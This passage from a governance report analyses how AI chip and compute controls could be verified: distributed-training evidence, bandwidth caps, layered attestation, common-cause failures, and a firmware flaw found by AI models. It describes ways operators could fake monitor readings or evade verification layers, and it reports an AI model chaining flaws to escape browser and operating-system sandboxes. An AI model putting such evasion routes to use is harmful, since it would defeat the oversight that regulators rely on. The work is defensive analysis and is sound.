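| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 over the whole run, mostly with consumer GPUs | 63% of the efficiency of H100s in one data center |

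*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained over the internet, in a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. At least 70 participants contributed over the run. They computed for 20 minutes at a time, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging results. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, against 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 of about the same size, which was trained on almost twice as much text. It did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the result shows that training over the internet can produce a competent model, but not that it can produce one close to today's best.

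*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days. It splits the model into seven stages, and each contributor's GPU holds only one. No participant has the whole model, so the model can be larger than any participant's memory. Contributors' machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, more than one change an hour on average, so a signed list of the cluster's members would quickly have been out of date.

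In the worked example, 48 chips could have done all of Covenant-72B's operations without exceeding their caps, and three could have done all of Pluralis-8B's. Neither run comes close to 10²⁶ operations. Rahman concludes from a simulation that distributed training could exceed every existing or proposed compute threshold while each site stays below the proposed size for registration. The simulation extrapolates from experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of a model to models up to 300 times larger. Covenant-72B did better than some of the simulation's assumptions, which makes the general conclusion more plausible, but the exact figures for the largest runs remain very uncertain.

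These results are evidence against the weaker version of the fixed set, the limit of 1 gigabyte per second that Ansari traces to the US Bureau of Industry and Security. Covenant-72B's communication figures assume downloads of at most 500 megabits per second, a sixteenth of that limit.

### How strict a communication limit would have to be

A much stricter limit may still work, because serving a model requires far less communication between servers than training one. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested this on two servers with two GPUs each. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while answering text requests averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation, the most demanding type of inference they tried, peaked at around 700 kilobytes per second. They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second.

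When they then trained with DiLoCo, total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but their monitor still detected the training because the traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes per second. This is encouraging, although they tested only a basic version of DiLoCo on a small model. The Covenant-72B training run compressed its messages by a factor of more than 146, so a similar method would probably be harder to distinguish from inference.

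Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that an operator could easily fake the readings, because their monitoring software runs on the operator's own machines. Loading a model onto a server also breaks the limit, so honest operators would need an exception. The limit wouldn't stop training within a single set of chips. It might not stop reinforcement learning either, which is mostly running the model rather than conventional training.

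Lucid Computing, a verification company, proposes putting the limit in network equipment outside the servers. Its design divides a data center into pods, each just large enough to serve today's largest models, and caps each pod's outside connection at 1 gigabit per second. Two other features make it harder for pods to train a model together. A pod's memory can hold only about a sixtieth of what training a model ten times larger would need. A router also sends each request to a random pod, so a pod holding one stage of a model couldn't reliably send its results to the pod holding the next.

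Lucid estimates that training a model ten times larger than today's frontier would take at least 350 times as many GPU-hours under these restrictions. The company generated the analysis behind this estimate with a language model, and nobody has built or attacked the design yet. Raising the cap on connection speed tenfold would make the penalty ten times smaller. Lucid concedes that the protection is weaker for models smaller than the current frontier. The design is therefore better suited to enforcing an agreement against training larger models than a fixed threshold such as 10²⁵ operations, which a smaller model can exceed if it trains for long enough.

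Honest operators would have to route a model's web searches and code execution through a separate machine outside the pod, because the pod itself could only answer requests. The inspecting party would no longer have to rely on the GPUs' reports of their own use, but it would have to rely on the network equipment and the router. Someone would also have to inspect the servers for undeclared connections, including wireless ones, and keep the servers physically secure.

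Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that they ask how far strict limits can hold back chips that are already under supervision, while Rahman asks whether regulators can safely leave chips unmonitored because they have only internet connections. The evidence so far suggests that very strict limits could make large-scale training impractical in a supervised data center, and that regulators can't assume that slow connections make unmonitored chips harmless.

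For those chips, Rahman considers internet bandwidth caps and traffic monitoring unsuitable, and recommends a chip registry with location checks, supported by whistleblower programs and short-notice inspections. Rahman would also require operators to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Existing and proposed reporting rules measure cluster size only by computing speed, but memory determines how large a model fits at one site. Rahman estimates that this change would force an evader to run about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality. Each additional site needs equipment and staff, which gives investigators more chances to find the operation.

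### What limits on single chips can still do

A limit on each chip makes a large cluster more expensive but doesn't cap its size. For example, IFP, a Washington think tank, considered what would happen if export controls let Chinese companies buy NVIDIA's B30A, a weaker chip than the B300. It estimated that a B30A cluster would cost only about 20% more than a B300 cluster with the same overall performance. A stricter limit would presumably raise the cost further, because a developer would need even more chips, servers and cables to match the B300 cluster.

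Some US export rules already restrict chips by their performance, and others restrict what buyers may build with them. *The H20 Problem*, from the think tank IFP, argued that sales of NVIDIA's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, violated the restrictions on supercomputers. Shortly afterward, NVIDIA disclosed that the US government had told it the same thing. The supercomputer rule was useful because it covered what the buyers were building, which no one could tell from the H20's specifications.

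Records from single chips can also be combined into a count for the whole cluster. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, the types of chip a customer uses, how the customer's GPUs are connected, and how much power and bandwidth they use. Ansari rates this information as available now because the companies collect it for billing. A signed count from each chip would be harder for the operator to alter than a billing record. The security module that CNAS proposes could provide a common platform for such counts and for license checks.

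Per-chip caps also limit how much an owner with few chips can compute. If an owner has 500 chips, each capped at 10²² operations, the chips can perform at most 5 × 10²⁴ in total, half the EU's threshold. A regulator that trusts the caps and the list of chips doesn't need to know what the owner was running, unless those chips were contributing to someone else's job. It could then concentrate on owners with enough chips to exceed the threshold by themselves, and on connections between smaller owners.

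## Do mechanisms at several layers add up to defense in depth?

Defense in depth means protecting something with several safeguards, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to get past the others. This works only if the remaining safeguards can still stop the attacker when one fails. Many of the safeguards proposed for governing AI chips can't do this, although proposals often list safeguards at several layers and describe them as defense in depth.

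Suppose the example server has secure boot, attestation, a confidential virtual machine that logs every job, and a seal on its case, all to support the operator's claim that nothing else ran. An operator who defeats any one of the four could hide a job, so they don't back each other up. The log is complete only if secure boot keeps other software from running, and the inspecting party can believe the log only if the attestation keys are still secret, which depends on the seal.

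Now suppose the inspecting party also has its own power meter on the server's cable. A secret job would show up in the meter's readings even if the operator had falsified the log. To hide the job, the operator would have to defeat both the log and the meter.

If four safeguards each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another, a guarantee that needs all four to work fails about 34% of the time, while a guarantee that needs only one of them to work fails 0.01% of the time.

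Many designs with several layers work only if every layer works. In Rowe's layered attestation, each layer attests to the one above, so a fault near the bottom can invalidate everything else. In composite attestation, the verifier needs all ten reports from the example server. Proof of Cloud adds a TPM to the CPU's attestation, but a key stolen from either could in principle be enough to fake the server's location. Each part of these designs closes a gap that the others leave open, but none is a backup for another.

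### How shared causes undo redundancy

If three safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all three fail together once in 1,000 times (0.1³). A single fault that defeats several safeguards at once is called a common-cause failure, and even a small chance of one can exceed the chance that the safeguards all fail independently.

Engineers developed the beta-factor model in the 1970s to account for such failures in nuclear reactors, where a backup pump might fail for the same reason as the main one. The model splits each safeguard's failures into those with a cause of their own and those whose cause disables every safeguard at once. If *q* is the chance that a safeguard fails and β is the share of its failures with a common cause, the chance that *n* safeguards all fail is approximately

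β*q* + ((1 − β)*q*)ⁿ

If *q* and β are both 10%, each safeguard has a 1% chance of failing from the common cause and a 9% chance of failing by itself. Three safeguards then all fail with probability 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1 in 93. The table gives the results for other numbers of safeguards.

| Safeguards, each failing 10% of the time | No common causes | 1% of failures have a common cause | 10% of failures have a common cause |
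|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| Two | 1 in 100 | 1 in 93 | 1 in 55 |
| Three | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 508 | 1 in 93 |
| Six | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 | 1 in 100 |

If 10% of failures come from a common cause, going from three safeguards to six barely helps, because the common cause alone defeats all of them once in 100 times. Reducing common causes helps more than adding safeguards. Two safeguards with 1% of failures from a common cause are about as reliable as three with 10%.

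Reactor engineers can estimate β from records of equipment breakdowns. Nobody has such records for safeguards on AI chips, so the 10% is only an illustration. An operator trying to cheat would also search for common causes of failure, whereas equipment breakdowns are random.

Safeguards built by different people can still fail from common causes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. The versions were very reliable, and six of them never failed. But at least two versions failed on 1,255 of the tests, roughly ten times as many as expected if the versions failed independently.

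Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers who had never spoken to each other made mistakes in the same places. The experiment covered only students' versions of one program, so the factor of ten doesn't carry over to other systems, but it does show that writing programs separately isn't enough to make their failures independent.

Differences in attackers' capability can cause a similar pattern. Suppose one operator in ten has a state's help and a 50% chance of defeating any given safeguard, while the rest have a chance of about 5.6%. Each safeguard then fails 10% of the time on average. But three safeguards all fail in about one in 79 attempts, even if the safeguards share no parts, and state-backed operators account for nearly all of those cases.

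More safeguards also produce more false alarms. If six safeguards each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, an honest operator has about a 26% chance of facing at least one false alarm that year. Requiring two alarms before an investigation would cut this to about 3%, but a cheating operator would then have to silence only five of the six safeguards.

### Six ways to catch a cheater

Baker and colleagues make the strongest case for combining safeguards. They propose six verification layers, which they call "largely independent". The three technical layers are security features on the AI chips, network taps, and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people and are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They define a layer as something that can verify compliance by itself, so each layer needs a mechanism for every claim the inspecting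 party has to check.

| Claim | On-chip features | Network taps | Analog sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared jobs ran as described | Signed workload certificates | Comparing traffic with the declared job | Re-running random segments |
| Declared models meet the rules | Tests on the AI chips | Tests on separate chips | Tests on separate chips |
| Known data centers ran nothing else | A complete set of certificates | Looking for unexplained traffic | Comparing power use with declared jobs |
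| Nobody has a large hidden data center | Chips that refuse to run forbidden jobs | Tracking chips from factory to disposal | Sealed servers that refuse to run forbidden jobs |

Each of the personnel layers could apply to all four claims, because an employee might know about a false declaration, a secret job or a hidden building.

One working mechanism in a row of the table is enough to check that row's claim, but a layer can work alone only if every mechanism in its column works, because an operator needs only one claim that nobody can check. The proposal therefore provides defense in depth only if every row has several mechanisms that don't fail together. Some rows have less backup than the number of columns suggests. The only off-chip way Baker and colleagues list to check a declared model is to run tests on separate chips, so both off-chip layers appear to rely on the same tests. They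 also concede that chips that refuse forbidden jobs are only a partial backup, since inspectors would first have to find the chip factories and older data centers by other means.

The next table compares all 15 pairs of layers, with similar pairs grouped together.

| Pair | What they have in common | How one cause could defeat both |
|---|---|---|
| On-chip features and network taps | Vendor, firmware, encryption keys | Altered chips give the taps misleading keys |
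| On-chip features and analog sensors | Vendor | False specifications hide spare computing power |
| Network taps and analog sensors | Analysis cluster, inspectors, physical access | Someone compromises the cluster that judges both |
| On-chip features and either whistleblowers or interviews | The people able to alter chips | A small, loyal team makes the change and keeps quiet |
| Taps or sensors and either whistleblowers or interviews | Data-center staff | The technicians who bypass a device are the only witnesses |
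| Whistleblowers and interviews | Employees | The operator tells only a few trusted people |
| Intelligence and either whistleblowers or interviews | Human sources | The same secrecy works against all three |
| Intelligence and on-chip features | Computer security | Better security on the chips also keeps spies out |
| Intelligence and either taps or sensors | Little | A violation too small for any of them to notice |

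The chips' confidential mode conflicts with the network taps, because a tap on an encrypted link records only ciphertext. Baker and colleagues suggest sharing the keys with equipment that the operator oversees, or leaving confidential mode off during normal use. If the taps depend on keys from the chips, a flaw in the chips could produce false results in both layers.

The strongest taps would read the traffic between individual AI chips, which would require modifying proprietary hardware such as NVLink. Taps between servers are easier to build but miss much of the traffic. Even the easier taps would have to sample or process data as it passes, because at 100 gigabytes per second one tap would fill a 1-terabyte drive in ten seconds. Baker and colleagues say such taps might mostly supplement the re-running of random segments, rather than serve as an independent guarantee. With the easier taps,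 the two off-chip layers might therefore give little more protection than one.

Both off-chip layers also need a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides secure, to analyze their data. A compromised cluster could approve false data from both the taps and the sensors. To see how a declared job should behave, the inspecting party might want to run it on the same model of AI chip as the operator uses. A backdoor in that model could then mislead the inspectors on their own equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest converting the job to run on chips from a supplier the inspecting party trusts. The inspecting party could instead emulate the operator's chips, but one expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs about 10,000 times as much and would be practical only for very small tests.

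The personnel layers rely on many people knowing about a large AI project. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 for Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. As AI models take over more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know about a violation, which weakens all three personnel layers at once. Baker and colleagues suggest training the models to refuse to work on violations and to report them. Someone could remove that training, but that person would then be another potential whistleblower.

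An operator can also evade several layers without tampering with any of them. If it could train a model on thousands of consumer devices, none of the three technical layers would detect the training, because they monitor data-center AI chips. The sensors might not detect a small deployment of a powerful model, because its power use would fall within their margin of error. Such a deployment would also involve so few people that the personnel layers would be unreliable.

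In the proposal's favor, defeating one layer can make another more likely to work. An operator who wants to alter chips needs people to find the flaws, open the hardware and install the changes. If this takes 40 people and each has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is about a 55% chance that at least one of them does. Baker and colleagues add that few people have the necessary expertise. One interviewee estimated that the United States has 100 to 200 hardware security researchers, so inspectors might be able to identify most of them and offer them a way to report violations. If a violation takes only two people, each with the same 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that inspectors hear of it this way is about 4%.

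The six layers look more like three groups: the chips, the equipment around them, and the personnel. Intelligence is the most separate of the personnel layers, since a state can intercept messages without an employee's help. If each layer failed 10% of the time and layers in the same group always failed together, all six would fail once in 1,000 times instead of once in a million. If 10% of each group's failures also came from a cause common to all three groups, all six would again fail about once in 93 times. Even that would be much better than relying on the chips alone, but calling the layers "largely independent" seems too generous.

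### Ten thousand safeguards on one chip

Petrie's embedded off-switch puts redundancy inside a single chip. The chip has thousands of security blocks, and each block needs a signed license to keep some of the chip's logic, such as an adder, running. Each license is valid only for a random number that the block generated, and the block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit.

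A chip whose adders are faulty in thousands of places is useless, so an attacker has to unlock the blocks without damaging the logic beside them. Petrie points out that this reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once. The blocks contain no secret to steal, and the latest chips have features too small for most circuit-editing machines to alter precisely. Even if an attacker could alter each block successfully 99.9% of the time, altering all 10,000 would work on only about one chip in 22,000.

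Identical blocks protect well against local tampering, because the attacker has to defeat each one separately, but they don't protect against a mistake in their shared design. If the license check has a flaw that lets an attacker reuse an old license, all 10,000 blocks have that flaw. A 5% chance that the design has a usable flaw is therefore a 5% chance that every block has it. In the beta-factor model, β is near zero for physical alterations and equal to one for design flaws.

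Petrie therefore proposes mixing several designs on each chip:

- Some blocks would use different signature algorithms, including ones that should resist quantum computers.
- Some would use a counter in place of the random number, in case the random-number generator is faulty.
- Some would share a secret key with the regulator and use no public-key cryptography.
- Some would use no cryptography at all. A block of this kind might store 10,000 secret bits and ask for 50 of them with each license.

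As long as every design controls logic that the chip needs, an attacker who breaks one still has to break the others. The designs therefore back each other up, but they would share some causes of failure. The same company might design all of them, and Knight and Leveson's result suggests that its engineers could misunderstand the same requirement more than once. The same factory would make them. If a program could route its work around the blocks, the number of blocks wouldn't matter. A thief who stole the regulator's keys could still issue valid licenses.

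Redundancy against cheating also puts honest owners at risk, because any block can shut off its logic by mistake. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one such fault. Manufacturers could add spare logic so that chips tolerate some faults, but an attacker could then damage some of the logic and still have a working chip.

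### One flaw in many manufacturers' servers

Buying servers from three different manufacturers may not prevent one firmware flaw from affecting them all, because most hardware makers build their boot firmware from the same open-source code, EDK II. Harper (2026) reports in *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* that virtually all major server manufacturers use it, and that a flaw disclosed in October 2026 also affected a hardened version maintained by Microsoft.

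The flaw is in the code that lets a server load its operating system over a network, as data centers often do when setting up many machines. According to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026), an attacker who can reach a server while it starts this way can run code before the operating system loads. In a laboratory, Google's researchers used the flaw to start an unsigned operating system with Secure Boot, the PC industry's version of secure boot, still enabled. TianoCore, the project that maintains EDK II, rated the flaw 9.5 out of 10.

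The mistake dates from April 2008. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) relays Anthropic's account that maintainers revised the code four times without catching the mistake, and that security auditors and automated tests also missed it. The package containing the code had no designated maintainer from mid-2023 onward, even after researchers disclosed nine other flaws in it in January 2024. Every manufacturer could reasonably have assumed that somebody else was maintaining the code.

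An outsider can attack only if they can reach the server during the short period when it is booting over the network, and they must know its firmware version to run code. These conditions hardly limit the operator of the example server, who controls the network, decides when the server boots and can look up the version. The firmware would also be genuine, so its measurement would match the manufacturer's reference value.

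The flaw could also have affected the inspecting party's own equipment. A trusted cluster for analyzing data from taps and sensors would probably consist of ordinary servers, many with firmware based on EDK II. The inspecting party could protect its cluster by turning off network startup, but only if it knew it needed to. A simple power meter or a whistleblower doesn't depend on EDK II. NVIDIA assumes in its threat model that an attacker may control a server's boot firmware, so the flaw shouldn't by itself expose a tenant's data on a GPU. The flaw mainly threatens the claim that a server can start only approved software.

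An advantage of shared code is that one fix can serve every manufacturer. If each manufacturer wrote its own network-boot code, auditors would have to check every version and could give each one less attention. Which approach is better depends on whether anyone audits the shared code and how quickly fixes reach the machines.

In this case, the second step has been slow. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) reports that the fix was added to EDK II on October 15, and that HPE's fixed firmware had build dates of November 11 to 13. Other manufacturers were still releasing updates model by model in December. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take months to reach servers in use. According to ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug*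 (2026), nobody had reported a real attack by December 2, but attack code was reportedly already public.

### What AI bug-finding changes

Google's AI system found the EDK II flaw in May, and an unreleased Anthropic model found it separately in early September by reading the code. Nobody had reported the flaw in the previous 18 years, so two discoveries within about four months suggest that anyone with a comparable model could have found it too.

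AI models can also exploit the flaws they find. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The model also combined four flaws into an attack on a web browser that escaped both the browser's sandbox and the operating system's. The two sandboxes are meant to provide defense in depth, because code that escapes one should still be inside the other. They work partly because finding and combining several flaws takes expert work. A model that can do this work cheaply weakens every defense that relies on attackers needing experts.

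AI bug-finding is therefore itself a common cause of failure. If it raised the failure rate of each of three safeguards from 10% to 20%, and a tenth of their failures had a common cause, the chance that all three fail would rise from 1 in 93 to about 1 in 39. The increase would be largest for complex software and smaller for safeguards such as a tamper-evident seal or an employee's conscience, which have no code for a model to search.

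The same models help with repairs. Anthropic's model wrote a correction for EDK II, tests for it, versions for older releases, and rules for detecting attacks. The company's researchers checked this work before sending the fix to the maintainers. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to lower the cost of formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as specified. They suggest starting with small programs, such as hypervisors with tens of thousands of lines of code, instead of a full operating system with millions. A proof could rule out whole classes of flaws in code that many manufacturers use, provided the specification and the hardware are correct.

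A speaker in *Exploring BMC Vulnerabilities*, a podcast from the firmware-security company Eclypsium, argues that AI may speed up the discovery of flaws more than their repair. Large vendors often combine many changes in one update, so a data center that needs only a few fixes may also get new settings and compatibility problems, and has to test the whole update before installing it. AI can help with the testing, but it can't make an unwilling operator install the update.

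Timing matters even more for hardware, because a designer who uses AI to search a chip for flaws before manufacturing can correct them, while a flaw found after millions of chips are in use may be permanent. Over time, AI could make new software and chips much safer while making older ones less trustworthy. An inspecting party would have to deal with both kinds in the same data center.

### A test for independence

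Anyone can check whether a proposal offers defense in depth by considering one guarantee and one way of breaking it at a time:

1. Write down the guarantee and a specific violation, such as an eight-hour secret job on a declared server.
2. Assume that the operator has defeated every safeguard except one. If the remaining safeguard would still expose the violation, count it. If it needs help from another, count the two together as one.
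3. Compare every pair that is left. Look for a common vendor, signing key, piece of firmware, analysis cluster, group of staff or point of physical access. If one theft, flaw, bribe or visit could defeat both, count them as one.
4. Consider how the operator could change its plan. It might use another building, run a smaller job, or tell only two people. Cross off any safeguard that would no longer notice.
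5. Find out who receives the alarms. If a single office can ignore them all, the safeguards have a common point of failure after detection.
6. Give a team of testers full control of one safeguard and see whether the others become easier to defeat. Knight and Leveson's experiment shows why testers should count joint failures instead of assuming that they are rare.

Suppose a proposal for the example server includes a signed log, a seal on the case, an inspecting party's power meter and a whistleblower program. Against a secret eight-hour job, the log and the seal count as one safeguard, because the log is believable only while the seal protects the server's keys. The meter counts separately if it has its own protection. But if the same technician could open the server and bypass the meter in one visit without leaving a trace, the log, seal and meter count as one safeguard. The whistleblower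 program counts as another if enough people would know about the job, so the proposal has at most three safeguards.

If the operator instead runs the job on undeclared servers in another building, the log, the seal and the meter have nothing to detect, leaving the whistleblower program as the only safeguard.
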